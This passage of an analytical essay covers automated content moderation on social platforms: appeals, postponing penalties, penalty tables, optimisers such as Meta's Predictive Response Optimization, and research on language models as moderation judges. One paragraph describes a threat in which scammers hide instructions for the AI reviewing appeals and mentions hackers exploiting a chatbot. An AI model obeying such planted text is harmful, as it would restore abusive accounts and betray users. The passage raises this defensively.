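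If a model classifies "You're dead on Saturday" as a threat, it will probably do so again when it reviews the same comment on appeal. A language model's answers can vary between attempts, so some appeals would succeed by chance, regardless of whether the user broke the rules.

Having a different model review an appeal helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each wrongly penalize 10% of innocent jokes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model would uphold about ten of every 100 wrongful penalties from the first. If both were trained on the same reviewers' decisions, it might uphold 60. The tests on African American English suggest that shared mistakes are common, since nearly all the models erred in the same direction. Using one of those models to review another's penalties would leave many of the wrongful ones in place.

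New evidence can change the result of an appeal even when the same model reviews it. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group in New York that celebrates the end of slavery, lost six accounts over alleged child exploitation. She later remembered that Meta had warned her shortly before the closure about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. Software could have found that warning in Meta's records within seconds. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

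In other cases the evidence is outside the platform. Meta suspended the Facebook page of Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 followers, over three job listings that its AI had flagged as fraudulent. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*, the newspaper's managers said they had verified the jobs with the companies, so a message from each employer might have settled whether the listings were real.

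Users can also invent evidence. A scammer could have a chatbot write a moving appeal for each of 500 accounts, attach forged documents, and hide instructions in the text for the AI reviewing the appeals. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Software that can restore accounts is an obvious target for the same people. An AI that reviews appeals should therefore give more weight to facts it can check, such as login records, than to a persuasive story.

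One sensible approach would be to let software grant appeals immediately but leave refusals to people. Something similar helped the No Kings account, when a second automated check identified its suspension as a mistake after about an hour. The software's errors would then favour the user, which is acceptable when the penalty is for an insult but not when the account is suspected of luring children. In the EU, staff would also have to supervise the appeals that software grants, because Article 20 applies to complaints that users win as well as those they lose.

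Human review of serious penalties is less expensive than the size of the platforms suggests. The 165 million appeals over two years average about 82 million a year. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 1.4 million hours a year, or the work of some 800 full-time reviewers across every platform in the EU. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,000 reviewers. Costs would rise further because easier appeals would attract more users and reviewers need managers and training, but Meta alone had revenue of $201 billion last year, according to Wallace. Platforms could also reserve ten-minute reviews for bans and use supervised software for most warnings.

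A person reviewing an appeal may simply agree with the software's verdict if they see it first, so the platform should show them the post and the user's explanation before the verdict. The reviewer also needs the authority to choose a milder penalty, because some users broke a rule but did not deserve to lose their account.

### What users find fair

The Oversight Board wants users to be able to give written reasons for an appeal, but an experiment suggests that this may not make the process feel fairer. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways of appealing against automated moderation with having no appeal. None of the designs made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself and also objected to automated moderation in general and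 to inconsistent enforcement.

Christina Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that American Facebook users considered moderation decisions by expert panels more legitimate than those by algorithms or juries of users. Whether people agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. The study covered moderation decisions in general, not appeals, but the result probably applies to appeals too. People who lose an appeal will often call it unfair even if the procedure was good.

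User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an appeal system. A better test would be to take a random sample of penalties, have experienced reviewers decide which were mistaken, and send the mistaken ones through the ordinary appeal process without telling the people who handle appeals. The share reversed would measure how well the process corrects mistakes, regardless of who usually appeals. The text box is still worth keeping despite Vaccaro and colleagues' result, because a user's explanation can change the outcome even if writing it brings little comfort.

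### Who bears the risk during an appeal

A platform could postpone a penalty until it has decided the appeal. An innocent user would then lose nothing, but a guilty one could go on harming people in the meantime.

Let *b* be the daily benefit of keeping a suspension in force if the user is guilty, *k* the daily harm if the user is innocent, and *c* the probability that a user who has appealed is guilty. The suspension should stay in force if

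*c* × *b* > (1 − *c*) × *k*

The reversal rate is the right figure to use here because the calculation concerns only people who have appealed. If 30% of appeals succeed and reviewers decide correctly, *c* is 0.7, and the suspension should continue if *b* is more than about 43% of *k*. The modest effect of longer suspensions on Roblox suggests that *b* may be small for ordinary violations. For a credible death threat, *b* is very large, and making the threatened person wait for the result of an appeal would be indefensible.

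Whether a penalty should wait for an appeal also depends on its purpose. A user who deserves a week's suspension for an insult deserves it just as much ten days later, and a short delay probably weakens deterrence only a little. But a suspension meant to stop an immediate threat has to start while the threat exists. Platforms could therefore postpone penalties that mainly express blame or deter, and immediately enforce those that protect someone from imminent danger.

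Postponement gives guilty users a reason to appeal. A spammer who gains two more days with each appeal will appeal every time, which raises *c* and slows the process for everyone else. The platform could limit postponement to established accounts or to one appeal every few months. It should not lengthen the penalties of users who lose their appeals, because that would also deter innocent users who doubt that anyone will read theirs.

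Some penalties are easier to undo than others. A platform can hold a video maker's advertising income during an appeal and pay it back with interest, but it can't give back a week lost to a suspension. Deleting an account's contents is the hardest penalty to undo, and Meta told Hanson in its reply that it would permanently delete all her information. If a platform did that before an outside body had ruled, a user who won the appeal would get back an empty account. Platforms should keep the data until the time for every appeal has run out.

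Innocent users currently bear most of the harm from a slow appeal. When a user wins under Article 21, the platform pays the dispute body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but it does not have to compensate the user under that Article for lost customers. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, was told to expect an answer from Instagram in one or two days but was still waiting after about 130, according to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*. If platforms owed users even a modest sum for each day of a wrongful closure, they would have a financial reason to answer sooner.

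## Programming a moderator to choose proportionate penalties

An appeal corrects a penalty only after the user has borne part of it. A platform can try to get more penalties right the first time by building proportionality into the software that chooses them. Its programmers could write a fixed table that assigns a penalty to each level of severity, or an optimiser that weighs proportionality against other aims, such as keeping users active. They could also give a language model written guidance and let it choose the penalty.

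### Tables and formulas

With a fixed table, two posts of the same recorded severity always get the same penalty, and users can look up what to expect. But the penalty can't reflect any fact the table leaves out. If the entry for a threat is "seven days", a user who deletes the threat and apologises gets the same penalty as one who repeats it.

A table can account for more facts and still be predictable. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a formula that imitates how Chinese judges set prison terms. It begins with a legal starting point, calculates a baseline sentence, adjusts it for the facts of the case and keeps the result within the legal minimum and maximum. In *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025), the adjustments for injury cases include confession, compensation,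 the victim's forgiveness, the victim's own fault and earlier convictions.

A platform could do the same. Suppose the penalty for a threat starts at ten days, naming a time and place adds 50%, and deleting the threat and apologising takes off 40%. A user who does all of this gets 10 × 1.5 × 0.6, or nine days. A minimum of three days and a maximum of 14 would prevent absurd results when many adjustments apply. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose the percentages. The percentages in the Chinese formulas are estimated from past sentences, so they reproduce the judges' habits, good or bad.

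### Proportionality as a cost

A table of penalties also leaves out their effect on the platform as a whole. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) applies control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats, to this problem. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, adjusts the heating and measures again. The paper's moderator does the same with the total harmfulness of posts, the number of posts and the engagement they receive. The loss for each is the square of its relative distance from the target, so if the number of posts is 20% below target, the loss is 0.04.

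The moderator looks for the penalties that make the total loss smallest, and that total includes a cost for disproportionate penalties. Each penalty has a range of severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, in which it counts as proportionate. Inside the range the cost is zero. Outside, it is the square of the distance to the nearest edge. For a post of severity 0.5, the costs are:

| Response | Proportionate range | Distance | Cost |
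|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Warning | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Demotion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ban | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The formula squares each mismatch, so one ban for this post counts as much as nine warnings for posts like it. This discourages large mismatches much more than small ones. The formula also treats leniency and harshness alike, since ignoring the post counts the same as banning its author. Morris would object to that, because he treated desert only as an upper limit.

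Tessa and colleagues deliberately chose to discourage disproportionate penalties rather than prohibit them, so that the moderator can impose one when the expected benefit elsewhere is large enough.

### The simulated platform

Tessa and colleagues compared six moderators on a simulated platform with 10,000 users, over 100 time steps and ten runs. One was a fixed table that applied the ranges above mechanically, and two were adaptive controllers.

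The predictive controller starts with the most harmful post and works down. For each post, it estimates how each possible response would change the loss now and at the next step, adds the lasting loss over 50 steps, and picks the response with the lowest total. The feedback controller first calculates how much correction the whole platform needs, based on the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in error. It then goes through the posts in the same order and picks the responses whose predicted improvement best matches the correction still needed.

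| | Fixed table | Predictive controller | Feedback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties per run | 46,819 | 71,566 | 55,516 |
| Loss from harmful posts | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Loss from lower activity | 0.154 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Loss from lower engagement | 0.161 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Loss from disproportionate penalties | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.004 |
| **Total** | **0.315** | **0.080** | **0.065** |

The fixed table never left its ranges, so its entire loss came from people posting less and getting less response. Its loss of 0.154 corresponds to a steady shortfall in activity of about 39%, compared with about 16% under the feedback controller. Both controllers chose milder penalties. The predictive controller never banned anybody, and the feedback controller banned people only briefly at the start.

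The table was a weak baseline for the controllers, though. It permanently banned users for a single post scoring 0.8 or more, had no temporary suspensions, and ignored earlier violations. A table whose harshest penalty was a week's suspension might have lost much less activity, so the result is stronger evidence against one-post bans than against tables in general.

How mild the predictive controller's penalties were also depended on how far ahead it planned. When it planned for only the present or one further step, it banned many users early on. With a horizon of 50 steps, it accounted for all the posts and engagement the platform would lose through a ban, and it mostly removed posts instead.

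### Permanent effects, equal ranges and a single score

In the simulation, a warning permanently makes a user's posts about 10% less harmful, and a removal makes them 20% less harmful and 20% less frequent. The figure for warnings comes from Yildirim and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, where the effect lasted a week. Tessa and colleagues also let effects add up, so five warnings could roughly halve the harmfulness of a user's posts. On a real platform the effect would fade and the moderator would have to keep warning people, so the simulated results are too favourable to mild penalties. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions simplify real behaviour.

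The ranges are also a choice. Making each one 0.2 wide treats the step from demotion to removal as equal to the step from removal to a permanent ban. If the range for bans began at 0.9, banning someone for a post scoring 0.85 would incur a loss of 0.0025 instead of zero. The fixed table also scores perfectly on proportionality by definition, because the same ranges are used to set its penalties and to judge them.

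The weakest part of the model is its measure of severity. Each post gets a harmfulness score like those from tools such as Perspective, which estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. This likelihood is closer to confidence than to severity. The simulation also treats the score as exactly right, so no innocent user gets a penalty, and it doesn't measure blame. Someone who quotes a slur to report it could get the same score as the person who used it. Chance and Chang report that Perspective is being withdrawn as platforms turn to language models, but a newer tool that also returned one number would have the same defect.

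Finally, two platforms with the same average squared error can treat individuals very differently. An average of 0.004 over 1,000 decisions could come from 400 that miss the range by 0.1, or from 44 that miss it by 0.3. In the second case, the platform might have banned 44 people whose posts warranted a demotion.

### Paying for other people's posts

Tessa and colleagues also simulated a surge of harmful posts, like one that might follow a contentious election. Total losses, including those from disproportionate penalties, rose to 1.241 for the fixed table, 0.912 for the predictive controller and 0.661 for the feedback controller. The predictive controller used nearly the same mix of penalties at each level of severity as in normal times, but the feedback controller became harsher towards posts scoring above 0.6, so a user could get a heavier penalty for the same post because many other people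 were posting harmful content.

This is sometimes defensible. "Let's get them tonight" is more dangerous when a crowd has already gathered outside someone's house, and the moderator can include that context when it judges the post's severity. But the crowd is no reason to be harsher to someone who insults a stranger's cooking on the same evening.

Deterrence is another argument for raising penalties when moderators are overwhelmed, because *h* / *p* rises as they catch a smaller share of violations. But the platform would have to make the increase public. It could announce that for the next two weeks a threat will bring ten days instead of seven, if ten days is still within what a threat deserves. Everyone would face the same rule and could adjust to it. An unannounced increase calculated post by post would not deter anyone, and it would violate parity.

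Two details of the feedback controller make the problem worse. First, its error is never negative, so its accumulated total never falls. After errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 followed by two steps exactly on target, the correction is still 0.6, so people who post after a surge has passed can still be treated more harshly because of it. Second, the controller uses up its correction as it works down the queue, so two equally severe posts can get different penalties depending on their place in it.

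Both controllers also count the activity and engagement that the platform would lose by penalising a particular user. Under the formula, banning a harasser who posts every hour to a large audience therefore counts as a greater loss than banning one whom nobody reads, which gives the popular harasser an advantage unrelated to what they deserve.

Conditions on the platform are a good reason to change precautions that imply no blame, such as slowing down everyone's posting or holding doubtful posts for review, but a poor reason to penalise an individual more than they deserve. An optimiser should therefore be free to choose any penalty up to a fixed upper limit. Increasing the weight it gives to avoiding disproportionate penalties is not enough. When Tessa and colleagues did this, both controllers kept closer to the proportionate ranges, but the feedback controller still went outside them in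 some cases.

### Meta's optimiser

Meta has tried a related system on real accounts. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) observe that research on online abuse concentrates on detecting it and neglects how to respond. Their system uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices using the results of earlier ones.

For each suspicious account, the system predicts how much abuse and how much lost legitimate use would follow from every available response. It combines them as

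abuse + *w* × cost

where *w* is the number of abusive posts that Meta would tolerate to avoid blocking one innocent post. Suppose that showing an account a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is hard for bots, would prevent 40 spam posts and lose one legitimate post, while disabling the account would prevent 50 and lose six. If *w* is 1, disabling is better, by 44 to 39. If *w* is 5, the CAPTCHA wins by 35 to 20. Every day the system retrains its predictions, and a controller adjusts the weights to keep total costs within a budget.

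Wilson and colleagues tested it in 2023 against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. The possible responses ranged from forcing a new login to temporarily disabling the account, and on Instagram they included a CAPTCHA, a warning and a code sent by text message. Existing hand-written rules determined the response for a random half of the accounts.

| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
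| Accounts in each half | About 546,000 | About 495,000 |
| Hand-written rule | Disable the account above a set score | Disable it or require account recovery, depending on its age, abuse score and recent history |
| Scraping | Down 59% | Down 4.5% |
| Days active | Up 1.4% | No clear change |
| Bug reports | No clear change | No clear change |

The researchers attribute the gap between the platforms to Facebook's better rules and to their own extra work on the Instagram version. As in the simulation, the optimiser's largest gain was over a very crude rule.

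The system's main advantage over a table is that it adapts when a response stops working. When a bug left some people stuck in a check that asked for photos of their face, the system stopped choosing that check on its own within two days. When scrapers learned to get past a new warning, the system's use of that warning fell from 13% of cases to 4%.

Predictive Response Optimization has no measure of blame or of what a past violation deserves, so its penalties are deserved only by accident. It uses an account's age, history and connections to predict what will happen next. Wilson and colleagues note that the term "false positive" does not technically apply, because the system doesn't determine whether anyone broke a rule. This matters much more when the system disables an account than when it shows a CAPTCHA, since solving a puzzle carries no accusation.

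The system protects innocent users mainly as a group. Meta's classifiers had at least 90% precision on the accounts in the trials, so most of the "days active" probably belonged to scrapers. If a tenth of the accounts were innocent and equally active, they could lose 10% of their active days without changing the average if the scrapers' active days rose by 1.1%. Wilson and colleagues also mention "power users", whose legitimate activity looks automated. They say this group is so small that treating it too harshly barely affects the overall figures. People in that group deserve fair treatment as much as anyone else, but optimising the overall figures does little to ensure they get it.

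Wilson and colleagues describe the system as "too lenient" when it isn't using its whole cost budget. An innocent user might therefore face a harsher response because other innocent users have so far suffered less than Meta was prepared to accept. Another user might get a response partly as a test of how well it works. Such experiments are easier to justify if every option is one the user could deserve anyway.

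Engineers can add interests that are missing from the system's calculation. When they noticed excessive enforcement on Instagram's mobile website, they made the system count lost activity there as a harm. Activity there then rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%, although this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Engineers could also program the system to disfavour penalties harsher than a user deserves, preferably with an upper limit on severity, but it would need an estimate of what the user deserves from another source. The method is a sensible way to choose obstacles for bots, but Wilson and colleagues leave open how well it would work against other kinds of abuse. It should not be used to choose penalties for insults and threats without that upper limit.

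### Language models as judges

A language model could supply such an estimate, since it can read a whole conversation and detect an apology or a quotation. Yet hardly any published research tests whether models choose well between warnings, suspensions and bans. Studies of moderation usually leave out the choice of penalty. In *The Gray Area* (2026), for example, six models only had to approve or remove Reddit comments.

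In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models Bluesky's written policy and asked them to label posts. In a random sample, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations, compared with 12% for Bluesky's own system. But only 55% of the posts Gemini flagged were violations, compared with all of those Bluesky had flagged. Proportionate penalties require good labels, but a model that correctly labels a post as a threat may still choose a grossly disproportionate suspension.

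Models can rank harmful material fairly consistently. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had models compare about 648 extracts from Swiss court rulings in pairs and pick the more severe of each pair. The rankings from separate groups of models had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.73, meaning they put about 86% of pairs in the same order. But models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), which used older models, students' rankings agreed more with experts' rankings than with the models'. Special training also seems to improve how well models judge severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) reports that a small model trained for this task beat GPT-4o by 23.9 points at sorting harmful AI answers into severity levels.

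The evidence on mitigating facts is less encouraging. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, for example because he regretted the violence, but GPT-4o ignored this and followed precedent. That was legally correct because the question was guilt. Remorse can matter when a court or platform chooses a penalty, so ignoring it then may be a mistake.

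In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. In most cases the statement made no difference. When it changed the verdict, the average effect was a harsher one in 15 of the 20 models. Expressions of remorse had no clear effect on half the models. They made some of the others more lenient and some more severe, apparently because the more severe models treated an apology as a confession. A better predictor was whether the defendant's background suited the juror the model was playing. The models chose between criminal charges, not penalties, but a platform that replaced one model with another could unknowingly start penalizing users more harshly for apologizing.

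A model may judge blame well but not choose penalties that reflect it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, models held patients responsible for harmful behaviour about as much as people did but were unwilling to let consequences follow. A moderator with the same tendency might recognise that someone who knowingly sells a fake diabetes cure is more to blame than someone who sincerely believes in it, yet give both the same penalty. Emotion can also affect the penalty. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering models towards anger tended to make them recommend harsher punishment when they reasoned step by step, but without such reasoning the effect sometimes shrank or reversed.

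The closest test of whether like cases get like penalties comes from criminal sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast online. They then had 16 models set prison terms for the resulting 177,100 versions. They found inconsistency and bias throughout, and neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had also learned the judges' biases.

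The wording of the guidance can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning and had models judge the conduct of AI agents under each version. The rewrites reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when a model was run again. Moving an exception to a separate section at the front had the largest effect in three of the four small models tested. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no reversals beyond those expected from rerunning it.

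Longer guidance can also make a model more lenient or stricter. Bluesky's detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, but in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer instructions cut the models' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.

People are also inconsistent, as in the sentencing experiment that Morris cited, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other on legal questions much more than models did. Consistency is an advantage if the shared answer is right, but models that agree may share a mistake, as they did with African American English.

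On this evidence, a platform should use a language model to find facts, not to decide how long a penalty lasts. The model could report whether the user quoted someone, named a place, or deleted the post. A published table would turn those facts into a range of penalties, and an optimiser could choose the mildest effective penalty in that range. The model's mistakes would still affect the result, but a reviewer could see which fact was wrong and correct it.

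### What to record for each penalty

An auditor can check such a system only if the system saves its reasons for each penalty at the time it imposes the penalty. The statement of reasons that the EU requires is a start, but it need not justify the length of a suspension. The example below is for a three-day suspension, and assumes that the footballer who commented "You're dead on Saturday" two days before the match meant it seriously.

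| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule, and the version in force | Threats of violence, version of 1 November |
| Material examined | The comment, the photo and the last 20 messages between the two users |
| Confidence, and how accurate such scores have been | 0.96; in last week's manual check, 95% of similar cases were violations |
| Evidence of harm | Names a day; the target says he is afraid |
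| Evidence of blame | Repeated after the target asked him to stop |
| Mitigating facts, including any the system looked for and did not find | Deleted after an hour; no apology; no sign of a joke |
| Earlier violations counted | None; one old strike for spam ignored |
| Range of deserved penalties | One to seven days without commenting |
| Next milder penalty, and why it was not enough | One day, which would end before the match |
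| Influence of platform-wide targets, budgets or experiments | None |
| Software | Versions of the model, instructions and table; three runs found the same facts |
| Human involvement | A reviewer read the exchange for four minutes before the suspension |
| Burden on the user | Three days without commenting; no lost income |
| What happened next | Any appeal, reversal or further violation, with dates |

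The entry on software follows a proposal by Weng and colleagues for a "Judge Card", which would disclose a model's version, how often it ran, how the software read its answers and the date of its last audit. A platform could store most of this information once for each version of its system and link every penalty to it. Since the records contain private messages, the platform should restrict access to them and delete them once the period for appeals and audits ends.

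Auditors also need to rerun saved cases, because a language model's written explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its decision. They could add an apology, translate a comment into another dialect or move an exception within the policy, and check whether the penalty changes when it should and only then. They would also need a sample of similar posts that were not penalised, to tell whether the platform had let other users off. The results should include the number of people penalised above the deserved range and the largest excess, since an average would hide both.

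When a moderation system pursues platform-wide targets, auditors should recalculate each penalty as if the platform were having an ordinary week. If a user received a ten-day penalty and the recalculation gives seven days, the extra three days were added because of other users' behavior.
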